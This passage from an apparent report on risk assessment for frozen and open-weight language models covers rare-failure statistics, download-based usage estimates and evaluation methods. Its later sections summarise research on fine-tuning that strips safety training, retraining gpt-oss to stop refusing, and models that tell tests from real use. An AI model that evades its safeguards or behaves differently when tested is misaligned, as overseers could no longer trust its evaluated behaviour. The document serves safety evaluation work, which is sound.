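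According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), large-scale use can turn low-probability events into "eventual certainties". This is true if use stays constant or follows the slower decline, though under the slower decline the chance of such an event is still only 42% after ten years. If use keeps halving, the chance never rises above 23%, because the total number of decisions the model makes is limited.

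A 23% chance of disaster is still very high. If the disaster costs $10 billion, the harm formula gives an expected loss of $2.6 billion, a thousand times the loss from ordinary errors. By Christiano's definition this deployment was never low-stakes, because a single decision can matter enormously. The 3% figure also assumes that somebody discovers the fault within 30 days by some means other than the disaster itself, since a correction made after the disaster can only prevent another one.

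The disaster may still be possible even if it never occurs in testing. Medical researchers face the same problem when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, warns that seeing no events does not show that a treatment is harmless. It recommends using the rule of three. If none of n participants suffered the side effect, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n.

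If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/p, so a longer run without failures would be surprising if the probability of failure were p or higher.

For a probability of one in 100 billion, the rule requires about 300 billion trials that are independent, representative of real use and free of failures. At the model's starting rate of 100 million decisions a day, this would take more than eight years. 300 billion trials is also over 11 times the number of decisions the model will ever make if its use keeps halving. So even if people used the model until they lost interest and no disaster happened, they still could not say with 95% confidence that the risk had been below one in 100 billion.

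Smaller tests are still useful. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that 299 prompts are enough to test for a harm that occurs in 1% of cases, if one accepts a 5% chance of passing a bad model. A public test of 520 prompts is well above that. But if the feared rate of a harm is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even a clean result on 100,000 prompts can't halve the odds that the true rate is the feared one rather than half of it. The disaster in the example is more than a million times rarer than that threshold. Kaur argues that for such harms developers should stop asking for bigger tests of this kind and look for other evidence.

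*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used a million evaluations for each type of school maths problem. On one type, the smaller gpt-oss model, the one on the dental practice's laptop, failed about once in 3,900 attempts. When a model made no mistakes, the upper limit on its failure rate was still 5.3 in a million. An assessor could use an error rate measured this way in the harm formula if the test problems resembled the real work.

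Jones and colleagues forecast rare dangerous answers by measuring how likely each test request is to produce one, even if it usually doesn't, and extrapolating from the riskiest requests. When they used 900 requests to predict the risk across 90,000, their forecasts of misuse came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. They report useful forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. If the method worked as well at much larger sizes, a test of 26 million requests could forecast the risk over the model's 26 billion decisions. But the forecasts depend on the ten riskiest test requests, and on the test requests resembling those in real use. The developer must also know which behaviour to look for.

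Another way to estimate the chance of a disaster is to divide it into steps. For example, an agent might destroy a hospital's records only if it picks the wrong system (one chance in 10,000), then skips the backup (one in 10,000), and then ignores a warning (one in 1,000). Multiplying these gives a one in 100 billion chance of all three, and testers could measure each step with far fewer trials than the whole sequence would need. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces this method, called multilevel splitting, to work from 1951. Testers must measure each probability in situations where the earlier steps have already gone wrong, since an agent that has picked the wrong system may be more likely than usual to skip the backup. The method also can't account for a route to disaster that nobody has thought of.

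Limiting what one decision can do is a more dependable remedy. If the hospital gives the agent no permission to delete records, nobody needs 300 billion trials to show that it won't delete them by that route. The hospital can impose this restriction on its own copy. The developer of an open-weight model can recommend it but can't make everyone else adopt it.

### Reasons to expect less harm

These calculations may seem too pessimistic, since many things could reduce the harm even if the weights never change.

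People stop using old models without being told to, and the figure of $2.6 million already includes this decline. But total use can fall without each copy being used less. The insurer will probably sort 2,000 letters a day until it switches the tool off. For a single customer, use therefore usually stays flat until it stops abruptly, and the total harm is the daily harm multiplied by the number of days.

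Even if the developer can't recall an open-weight model, any operator who notices a fault can stop using it. Suppose that 1,000 firms each use the same model to sort 2,000 letters a day, and all of them start getting a new government form that the model misreads. If nobody acts, the faulty model will sort a billion letters over 500 working days. If 900 of the firms correct their copies after 25 days and the other 100 never do, the total falls to 145 million, more than two-thirds of it from the 100 firms that did nothing.

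The 1,000 firms' copies have identical weights, though, so the new form confuses all of them in the same week, and the firms shouldn't be counted as independent safeguards. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) makes a similar assumption about a care robot with three safety layers that have failure rates of 5%, 10% and 8%. If the layers failed independently, any given pair would fail together less than 1% of the time. The paper assumes 2%, because the layers share a language model. That figure is illustrative, and it concerns parts of one robot rather than separate companies, whose different instructions and filters should make their failures somewhat less alike. The similarity also helps, because a fault that one firm discovers is probably in the others' copies too, and a warning could reach all of them.

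A frozen model has a safety advantage over a model that keeps learning. Christiano required that AI systems be unable to corrupt their own training quickly, and a model with no further training meets this requirement automatically. It also can't acquire a new fault from a bad update, as GPT-4o did in 2025. Avoiding bad updates can matter more than improving accuracy. Suppose the insurer's frozen sorter makes $2,500 worth of mistakes a year. An updated model might halve that, but if one bad update a year misdirected a tenth of the letters for four days, at $5 each, it would add $4,000 and leave the insurer worse off than with the frozen model.

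Freezing a model doesn't limit what it can do outside training. A frozen agent with access to a company's bank account can still empty the account. It could also affect other models if a developer trained them on its outputs. Freezing prevents new faults but preserves existing ones, and the model's error rate may rise as the world around it changes.

The most hopeful argument is that developers will continue to correct newer models, which could then limit the damage done by old ones. The insurer might have a newer model check the old sorter's work. If it caught 90% of the mistakes before they did any harm, the expected loss would fall by 90%, even though the old model had not improved. Christiano's definition already allows for some of this help, because it assumes that an aligned model makes all later decisions and can repair any damage that is repairable.

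How much this helps depends on whether the mistake passes through a newer model. A bank's up-to-date fraud detector could stop a bad payment by somebody else's outdated agent, because the payment has to go through the bank. The dental practice's letters go straight from the laptop to the patients, so a letter with the wrong instructions for taking antibiotics would reach the patient without a newer model checking it.

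## Estimating how long a version will stay in use

The number of decisions a version has left depends on how much people use it now and how quickly they will stop. For a single customer's copy, an assessor can usually find out both. The insurer's sorter handles 2,000 letters a day, and somebody in the IT department can look up how long the company kept its last few pieces of software. If it usually keeps them for four years, the sorter will probably outlast the two years planned for it and sort two million letters instead of one million.

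For open weights, nobody has either number. OpenAI doesn't know whether the dental practice still uses gpt-oss, or whether it ever did. An assessor has to rely on indirect evidence of use, and the easiest to find is the download count on Hugging Face.

### What a download counts

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 open language models and defines a download as any request to the server that holds a model's files. Hugging Face's figures include repeat downloads by the same user, according to its *Hub documentation*. A test program that fetches a model again every time an engineer changes some code could therefore add hundreds of downloads a day without producing any decision that anyone acts on. Lambert and Brand warn that automated programs inflate the counts of small models in particular. Coding agents also fetch files from the site, and their traffic is growing,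 according to Hugging Face's public dataset *agent-usage*.

Downloads can also understate use, and by much more, since a company can copy one download to all its servers. The payments company Stripe handles 50 million calls a day with open models on its own machines, according to @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026), a Japanese account of a report by Mozilla. Those calls add up to about 1.5 billion a month and may come from only a handful of downloads. But many downloads lead to no real use. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that, in Mozilla's survey, only 51% of developers who use open models get them into production. The three million monthly downloads of gpt-oss-120b that Casper and colleagues reported are therefore compatible with almost any number of decisions.

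Copies also complicate download counts, because other people often upload their own versions of a popular model, for instance compressed to run on a laptop. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) traced such copies and derivatives back to the original developer. The site's articles are machine-written, so its figures need some caution, but they come from a daily record of Hugging Face's own statistics. In September 2026, 70% of the downloads of Mistral's models were of copies on other accounts, against 38% for Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, and 8% for OpenAI's. An assessor who counted only the downloads from Mistral's own pages would have to multiply by more than three to get the total.

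Even the number of derivatives is uncertain. *Hugging Face报告* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news account of Hugging Face's autumn 2026 report, puts derivatives of Qwen at more than 170,000. Alibaba had already claimed more than 300,000 in August, according to Fortune (2026). Neither figure measures how many derivatives are in use.

The period a download figure covers also matters. Fortune reported that Alibaba's models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives more than 3 billion as the cumulative total across all platforms, and about 2 billion for Hugging Face alone in 2026. A monthly rate calculated by dividing the larger number by six could therefore be badly wrong.

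Hugging Face's own download figures can also mislead. The standard figure covers only the last 30 days, as a forum user explained in *Model download statistics*, so it can fall from one day to the next. The all-time total can fall too. Another user, in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, recorded a 10.4% drop over five days for DeepSeek-V4-Pro in June 2026. Calculating new downloads by subtracting one total from the next would have given a negative number.

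A developer can get better data about its own models. Publishers on Hugging Face's most expensive plan can get a log of individual requests, with users' identities removed, and use it to count unique downloaders. An assessor can reasonably ask the developer for this log, though it can't show what happened to a file after it was downloaded.

### How quickly downloads fall

Download counts are a better measure of how interest in a model changes than of how much people use it. If repeat downloads are always half the total, for example, comparing months still gives the right rate of decline.

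Lambert and Brand give cumulative totals for several models at fixed times after release. For DeepSeek OCR, a small model that reads text in images, subtracting each total from the next gives the increase in each period.

| Days since release | Downloads | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | 4.3 million | 143,000 |
| 30–60 | 5.1 million | 170,000 |
| 60–90 | 3.4 million | 113,000 |
| 90–180 | 8.6 million | 96,000 |

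If the daily download rate falls from a to b over d days, the half-life is d × ln 2 / ln(a/b). Downloads fell by a third between the 30–60 day period and the next one, whose midpoints are 30 days apart, so the half-life was about 51 days. An assessor who fitted a curve at that point would have predicted a little over 50,000 downloads a day for the following three months. The actual figure was almost twice that, because the decline had slowed to a half-life of about 240 days.

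A lengthening half-life suggests that use may be following the slower kind of decline, in which the total number of decisions has no limit. Four periods from one model are too few to confirm this, but they do show that a curve fitted soon after the peak can badly underestimate later use, since people who were merely curious about a new model leave first.

Other models have hardly declined so far. By 23 May 2026, people had downloaded gpt-oss-120b 37.8 million times, or roughly four million times a month since its release in the summer of 2025. Lambert and Brand also compared each model's total with that of the tenth most downloaded model of similar size at the same age. gpt-oss-120b had 19 times as many downloads as its comparison model after a week and 20 times as many after six months. MiniMax M2.1 had four times as many as its own comparison model after a week but had fallen behind by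 day 90, so high early downloads are weak evidence that a model will stay in use for long.

Llama-2-7b, which Meta released in July 2023, had 31.2 million downloads by the same date in May 2026. That is an average of about 900,000 a month, but nearly all of those downloads could have come in the first year. Models that don't generate text provide better evidence of lasting demand. According to The Stochastic Parrot, the account with the most downloads outside language models in September 2026 was Nils Reimers's account, nreimers, with 258 million. Most of those were probably downloads of MiniLM, a small model for comparing sentences that he uploaded in 2021. Programmers have built it into many search tools, whose users may not know it's there.

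The Stochastic Parrot recorded that monthly downloads of Meta's models as a group fell from 50.7 million to 40.8 million over the year to September 2026. At that rate, downloads would take more than three years to halve. An individual old model may be declining faster, because the group includes any new releases. Meta's share of all downloads fell much faster, by about 71% in the same year, because total downloads almost tripled. That is a half-life of less than seven months. An assessor who used market share would conclude that people were abandoning Meta's models, when most of the fall in share came from newcomers choosing other models.

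Download counts for the same models can also differ. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put downloads of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at more than 500 million in 2025 alone. Lambert and Brand count only 476 million for the whole Llama family from late 2023 to March 2026. They tracked a chosen list of models and removed suspicious spikes from the older data, which may explain part of the gap. It doesn't matter much which count an assessor uses, but a half-life calculated from one count at the start and another at the end would be meaningless.

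Longer series are available for fitting a curve properly. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues released the weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025 with their paper *Economies of Open Intelligence*. For newer models, Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists recent and all-time downloads, which someone could save every month to build a series. The series should come from models similar in size and popularity to the one being assessed. An average over all models would be useless, because 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories account for 99.2% of its downloads, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report.

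### Copies that outlast the downloads

A download usually marks the beginning of a copy's use, so downloads can fall long before use does. Suppose that a model's daily downloads halve every 110 days, but half of any group of copies is still running after two years. The number of copies in use will then keep growing for almost a year after release, by which time daily downloads will have fallen by nearly 90%. Someone who tracked only downloads would think the model was almost out of use when its use was at its peak.

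Real download counts include both first-time downloads and repeat downloads by servers already running the model. The repeat downloads do follow use, but their share differs from model to model. So a half-life based on downloads is probably too short for a model that people install once and leave alone, like the one on the dental practice's laptop.

It would help to know how long people keep their copies, and Mozilla's survey gives some idea of why they stop using them. According to @IT, developers who had given up open models were more likely than those who still used them to complain about performance (by 12 percentage points), fitting the model into existing systems (11 points), and maintenance and updates (10 points). The receptionist at the dental practice has none of these complaints. Her letters come out well enough, and nobody has touched the model since it was installed.

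Old versions of ordinary software can also stay in use after newer ones are released. By May 2026, Hugging Face's library for downloading models had reached version 1.16.1, but pepy.tech's *huggingface-hub* shows that the most downloaded version over the previous three months was 0.36.2, with 14.7% of downloads. Updating the library is free and usually takes one command. People probably kept using the old version because other programs required it. A company can likewise keep an old model because it has built several tools around that model's behavior.

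Derivatives can also keep a model's weights in use for longer. Lambert and Brand found that about 10% of new derivatives each month were still built on Llama models, although Meta had released few models in the previous year. If the insurer's supplier builds another telephone model next year on weights from 2024, an assessor should add the new model's calls to the 2024 model's total, at least for faults that survive the extra training.

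### Requests and servers

Routing services offer a more direct measure of use. They pass requests from many customers to models on different hosts, so they can count the text that each model processes. OpenRouter, one of the largest, publishes its figures in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In June 2026, according to @IT, DeepSeek V4 Flash processed 18.4 trillion tokens there. That is 9.2 billion decisions if each takes 2,000 tokens, but only 920 million if the typical decision is a step by an agent that first reads 20,000 tokens of code. The assessor therefore needs to know what people were using the model for.

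Data from routing services has a more serious bias, because their customers can switch models most easily, and may only need to change a name in a settings file. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Their data covered only the ten most used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Meta model was in the top ten. Still, Meta's share clearly collapsed, in the same year that Praas and colleagues counted more than 500 million downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2.

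Traffic can rise just as suddenly. Gillin (2026), in *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*, reports that open-weight models' share of tokens on another routing service, run by the software company Vercel, rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. These figures cover customers who switch readily between models, and they exclude users like the insurer's fraud team, which runs its model on its own workstation.

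Researchers can also search the internet for machines that respond to requests as common model-running software does. Repeating the search every few months would show how many of the same machines still ran the same version, which download and token counts can't show. But the search would find only machines that accept requests from anyone. Careful companies keep their models behind firewalls, so it would probably find a student's forgotten server but miss a company such as Stripe. It also wouldn't show how heavily each machine was used, so an idle server would count as much as one that made a million decisions a day.

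### Old versions of hosted models

The provider of a pinned version already has the data to estimate how long that version will stay in use. To bill correctly, it has to record which version handled each request, so it could easily calculate the share of traffic still on an old snapshot six months or a year after the successor appeared. Each customer has the same record for its own requests, and a routing service has it for the requests it forwards.

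The most used closed model on OpenRouter in June 2026 was Claude Opus 4.7, with 9.02 trillion tokens. Anthropic had released Opus 4.8 by 12 June, since by then it was offering that model to some users in place of Fable 5. Both names refer to fixed snapshots. Opus 4.8 ranked lower, so the older snapshot must have handled more than half of the two versions' combined traffic that month. This shows that customers don't all move to a better version immediately, even when they can switch easily. However, the newer model may have been out for only a few weeks, and the figures don't show how many customers would still be on Opus 4.7 a year later.

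An assessor should ask the provider what share of requests went to earlier snapshots at fixed intervals after their successors came out, and whether a few large customers sent most of those requests. If so, one customer's decision to stay could keep use high for years, or its departure could halve it in a day. The provider may refuse to answer because these figures are commercial secrets. The assessor can then assume that use stays constant until the retirement date, which gives an upper estimate unless use is still growing.

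### Fitting the curve

The first step is to choose a measure whose errors are likely to stay roughly constant. For most open-weight models this will be downloads, including those of copies under other accounts, recorded every 30 days so that the periods don't overlap. Downloads can supply only the rate of decline, so the starting number of decisions has to come from another source, such as the logs of a few operators. Traffic through routing services can serve as a minimum.

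Next, the assessor fits a half-life, leaving out the first weeks in which downloads are still rising. With several readings, the usual method is to plot the natural logarithm of daily downloads against time and fit a straight line. If h is the half-life in days, the line falls by ln 2 every h days. If the later points lie above the line, the decline is slowing, and the assessor should fit those points separately. A model that isn't out yet has no download data, so the assessor has to use the half-lives of similar models.

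An estimate needs more than one half-life, because a single figure would suggest far more certainty than anyone has. The table shows how many billions of decisions the invented model from earlier would make over ten years, starting with 100 million on the first day. It uses the half-lives found above and assumes that use declines as downloads did.

| Half-life | Everyone leaves in time | 1% of use never ends | 5% of use never ends |
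|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days (DeepSeek OCR, days 30 to 180) | 16 | 19 | 33 |
| 240 days (DeepSeek OCR, days 60 to 180) | 35 | 38 | 51 |
| 38 months (Meta's models) | 148 | 150 | 159 |

The last two columns show the effect of a small share of users staying for good. If a fraction s of the initial use never ends, the total over D days is (1 − s) times the ordinary total, plus s × u × D, where u is the number of decisions on the first day. When use halves every 110 days, a permanent 5% doubles the ten-year total, and after three years those users account for nearly all the decisions still being made. When the half-life is 38 months, the same 5% adds only 7% to the ten-year total, because many other people are still using the model.

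Early data can't reveal this group. With a half-life of 110 days, daily use after six months would be about 32 million decisions if everyone eventually left, and about 36 million if 5% never left. No available measure is accurate enough to distinguish the two. The people who stay may also be the hardest to reach, since someone who hasn't looked for a newer model in five years probably hasn't read the developer's warnings either.

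The highest total in the table is ten times the lowest. With the error rate and cost in the earlier example, expected harm over ten years ranges from $1.6 million to $15.9 million. If the deployment would be acceptable at both ends of that range, the assessor can stop there. If it would be acceptable only at the lower end, the approval depends on people leaving the version quickly, and somebody should compare the forecast with new readings every few months. For DeepSeek OCR, a forecast made on day 90 would have been wrong by almost half within three months.

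## Testing for what the model may become after release

The harm calculations so far have kept the error rate constant for years. It probably won't stay constant, even if the weights never change. An error rate is an average over the inputs that a model happens to receive:

**overall error rate = the sum, over all kinds of input, of (share of inputs × error rate on that kind)**

Suppose the insurer tests its sorter on last year's letters and finds an error rate of 0.1%. In the second year, 5% of the letters come from customers' own AI assistants, which write three polite pages and mention the burst pipe at the end. The sorter misdirects 20% of these. Its overall error rate is now 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, eleven times the rate in the test. At 500,000 letters a year and $5 a mistake, the annual cost rises from $2,500 to about $27,000. Running the original test again would not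 reveal the problem, because the sorter still handles the old kind of letter as well as before.

Someone has to check recent letters to notice the change. A clerk could read 300 randomly chosen letters a month, about one in every 140 letters, and raise the alarm if she finds two or more mistakes. She would then raise it in about 84% of months at the new error rate and in fewer than 4% at the old one.

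New connections can also change the cost of a mistake. At first, a clerk who gets the wrong letter forwards it. Then the insurer links the sorter to a program that cancels a policy whenever a letter reaches the cancellations department. If one in a hundred misdirected letters leads to a wrongful cancellation, at an average cost of $2,000, the mean cost of an error rises from $5 to about $25. Together with the new letters, this brings the annual harm to about $137,000, or 55 times the original forecast. The link also raises ρ, because a single misdirected letter can now leave a family uninsured when their house burns down.

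Attackers also learn. A test on randomly chosen inputs reveals little about the risk they pose, because an attacker looks for a phrasing that works and then reuses it. Anthropic could block such a technique in Claude Fable 5, but nobody can block one in every copy of gpt-oss, so a technique published this year will still work on an unchanged copy in 2030. Attackers can also practise on their own copy without anyone watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that they may use open-weight models to find vulnerabilities in similar closed ones.

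Even honest publications can make a fixed model more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page from a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a finding from October 2026 about GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build working attacks on six releases. A fix shows an attentive reader where the flaw was, so each new fix gives the model material that did not exist when the developer tested the model.

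### A model that was safe as tested

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models from scratch after removing text about dangerous biology from the training data. They tested the models on public questions about subjects related to biological weapons. These questions are harmless, but a model that can answer them can probably answer dangerous ones too. When the filtered models had to rate each possible answer without seeing the others, they did no better than chance. A developer who stopped testing there would have had good reason to think the models couldn't help anyone build a weapon.

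The researchers then built a second test from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write multiple-choice questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. In the "closed-book" version, a model received only the question. In the "open-book" version, it also received the abstract, and the filtered models then performed well, much like models trained on unfiltered data.

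The same thing could happen to a published model a year or two after release. If somebody connects it to a search tool that fetches scientific papers, it can answer questions that it failed in testing, because the prompt now contains knowledge that the weights lack.

The open-book test probably exaggerates the danger, since the researchers gave the model exactly the right abstract. In real use, someone or something would have to find that abstract first. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could read the papers directly, so the model might add little. Experts also search their own field better than novices do, and the same may be true of models, though Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models. Still, the result shows that a model's lack of knowledge is a weaker assurance of safety than it sounds.

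### What further training does

The further training that the insurer's telephone supplier did is called fine-tuning. People usually do it to adapt a finished model to a particular job. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards. It bases this warning on 2023 work by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues, who saw this happen with widely used datasets. They also found that a small number of deliberately harmful examples could undo the safety training.

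Later studies found the same weakness in methods designed to go deeper than ordinary safety training. One of these, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues applied it to their unfiltered model, then trained the result on ordinary Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons, and the protection rapidly wore off. The filtered models' scores on the dangerous subjects didn't change under the same treatment. The Framework also reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples had broken some of the best "unlearning" methods, which try to remove knowledge from a trained model.

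A likely explanation, which O'Brien and colleagues quote from 2023 research, is that fine-tuning seldom changes a model's underlying abilities. It usually adds a thin "wrapper" that more fine-tuning can remove. If so, safety training that comes late in a model's development is particularly easy to lose.

Casper and colleagues list other common modifications that can impair safety, including removing some of the weights, compressing them, and merging two models. People make these changes for innocent reasons, such as fitting a model onto a laptop. In September 2026, most downloads of Mistral's models were of copies on accounts other than Mistral's, so many users may be running a version that Mistral never tested.

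A derivative can be better than its original in some ways. The supplier trained its model to handle telephone calls, and it probably handles them much better than the original did. But a supplier who tests only how the model handles calls will see an improvement and may not notice that something else has been lost. For example, the original model might have refused to read out a customer's bank details to an insistent caller, and the new one might read them out.

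The Framework asks developers to retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, the later stages of training, the model's architecture, its tools and abilities as an agent, or how they release it. The list is sensible for suppliers and customers too. Before the insurer installs a new version of the telephone model, it should ask when the supplier last ran the safety tests, and on which version.

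Some people deliberately remove safeguards from open-weight models. Casper, in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, puts the number of models altered this way at 7,000, though that count doesn't show how many people use them.

Most users would not know how to make such a model, or want to, but the Framework points out that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to download. The assessor therefore has to consider what the most capable holder could make from the weights, as well as what a typical user would do with them.

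### Testing weights that nobody can take back

Before publishing weights, a developer should test them without service guardrails. It should then train the most dangerous version that a skilled holder of the weights could make, test that version too, and compare the results with what people can already get.

The first and easiest test is to download or copy the weights to a separate machine and run them there, without the provider's filters or hidden instructions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI evaluated GLM-5.2, an earlier model from Z.ai, and found that in hacking and biology it trailed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, by no more than a few months. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks SaferAI set it in offensive hacking or in biology with both peaceful and harmful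 uses. Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test.

Refusals are much less reassuring in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, where customers can't retrain the model to comply and the provider can watch for people trying to get round the refusals. An open-weight model that refuses a task may still be able to do it, and somebody may later train the refusals away. The Framework therefore treats the results of ordinary tests, in which testers send requests and read the answers, as only a lower limit on the worst the model could do. It also warns that the most capable models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could make the results misleading even before anyone modifies the weights.

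### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI looked for the worst case before it published gpt-oss. The researchers worked on a nearly finished version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, who could not build a comparable model from scratch but could train this one much further.

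The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. They used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model when it complied. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model answered difficult science questions as well as before.

They then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it on specialist questions and gave it a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

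They compared the results with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, three open-weight models that people could already download. They also used o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model at that level could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For the biology comparison, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. Where they could, they also compared the models with human experts.

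Testing only the version that a developer intends to publish can be misleading, as one of the biology tests shows. The test requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, and human experts score about 20%. The safety-trained gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After the additional training, it scored higher than the experts.

The model did less well on other tests. It remained worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had made extra training data for that skill. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was generally the most capable of the open-weight models. On tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

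Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts might not stop someone searching for flaws in software on a private computer, but they would probably expose an attacker on a live system. In harder exercises that imitate an attack on a whole network, no model succeeded without hints.

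OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field, even after this training. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI was testing its own product, which it wanted to release. But few attackers could match its training methods, and Wallace and colleagues were fairly open about what they might have missed. Their training data was small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and they gave the model only simple tools. They also thought somebody might get further by putting back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before training.

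The estimate also dates from 2025. Many of the model's failures at hacking came from problems that had little to do with hacking, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools, and abandoning promising approaches too early. Better software around the model could correct some of these habits without changing the weights, and such software will probably keep improving while copies of gpt-oss remain on people's machines. An assessor who relies on an old worst-case test should therefore ask whether anyone has repeated it with current tools and training methods.

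### Comparing the model with what is already available

If attackers can already download an equally capable model, publishing another may do little extra harm. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) uses this reasoning to conclude that publishing the model it assessed was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe, because the model did no better than Qwen3-Coder, gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick on tests of chemical and biological knowledge.

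The comparison's value depends on which models it includes and how they are tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam with twelve open models, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and gpt-oss-120b. It uses each model's highest reasoning-effort setting, which matters because a model given little time to think may look weaker than it is. But the models answered the knowledge questions without tools, and in OpenAI's study, the browser was one of the main reasons the retrained model did better in biology.

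A fair comparison would also retrain the older models. Wallace and colleagues lacked the capacity to do this, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with DeepSeek or Kimi. This error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, which is the safer error. A developer who retrained only the older models would make the new one look less dangerous by comparison.

Comparing a model with those already available can't by itself show that its release is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, and the Code World Model report then compared its own model with gpt-oss. Each published model becomes part of the standard for the next. If each release may score four points more than the best available model, ten successive releases could all pass while raising the best score by 40 points. Wallace and colleagues warned of this and asked developers to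 consider the absolute level of risk too. OpenAI's High threshold is an absolute limit because it doesn't change when competitors publish a more dangerous model.

### Few developers run these tests

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in developers' public statements that they were thoroughly testing what open-weight models could do after someone removed the safeguards. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported adversarially fine-tuning it before release.

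A later review suggests that this had barely changed. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most evaluation practices suit closed models and fail to account for risks specific to open weights. They ask developers to adopt approaches that do, which they call proportional evaluation. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all of their requirements (PE1 to PE4), and most met none.

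Reviewers in particular fields want similar tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), for instance, recommends that before releasing a model with potential for biological misuse, developers measure its performance after adversarial fine-tuning.

Some developers may have run such tests without publishing them, so an assessor should ask. The insurer should ask what its fraud team's copy of the model might become. It can't spend a million dollars trying to turn that copy into a weapon, and it doesn't need to, since attackers can get the same weights elsewhere. But if the fraud team plans to train the model on old claims, somebody can train a trial version first and rerun both the accuracy and safety tests.

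### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

Tamper resistance is how well a safeguard inside the weights survives further training or editing. The most promising approach seems to be to keep the model from ever learning dangerous material.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this with models of 6.9 billion weights, about a third the size of the model on the dental practice's laptop. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens of text. To build the filter, they had a language model collect suspicious terms from biology papers. A simple program then searched the training documents for these terms. More than 90% of the documents contained too few of them to cause concern and were kept without further checks. In the full version, a small classifier checked the rest and removed those it labeled dangerous. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every document the search had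 flagged, about 8% of those in the main stage of training.

The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of unrelated knowledge and common sense, although the filter also removed many harmless documents.

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on about 300 million tokens of biology text in up to 10,000 steps, each a slight adjustment to the weights. The models remained substantially resistant throughout this training. Safeguards that the researchers had added after the original training failed more than ten times sooner.

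This was a strong result for the field, but the attack was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two advanced chips, which would cost $136 if each chip rents for $4 an hour. Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, imagined an attacker with at least a million dollars. A richer attacker could train for longer, but this might not help much without more of the right text. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much needing to find such text would hinder an attacker.

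O'Brien and colleagues also found that filtering couldn't prevent the models from using an abstract in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking did prevent this, but no combination of defences worked once the researchers also fine-tuned the models. They tried teaching the models false biology too, hoping to make real biology harder to learn. This gave no convincing benefit, and often made the filtered models better at the test questions. The researchers suspected that the false documents had made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess the answers.

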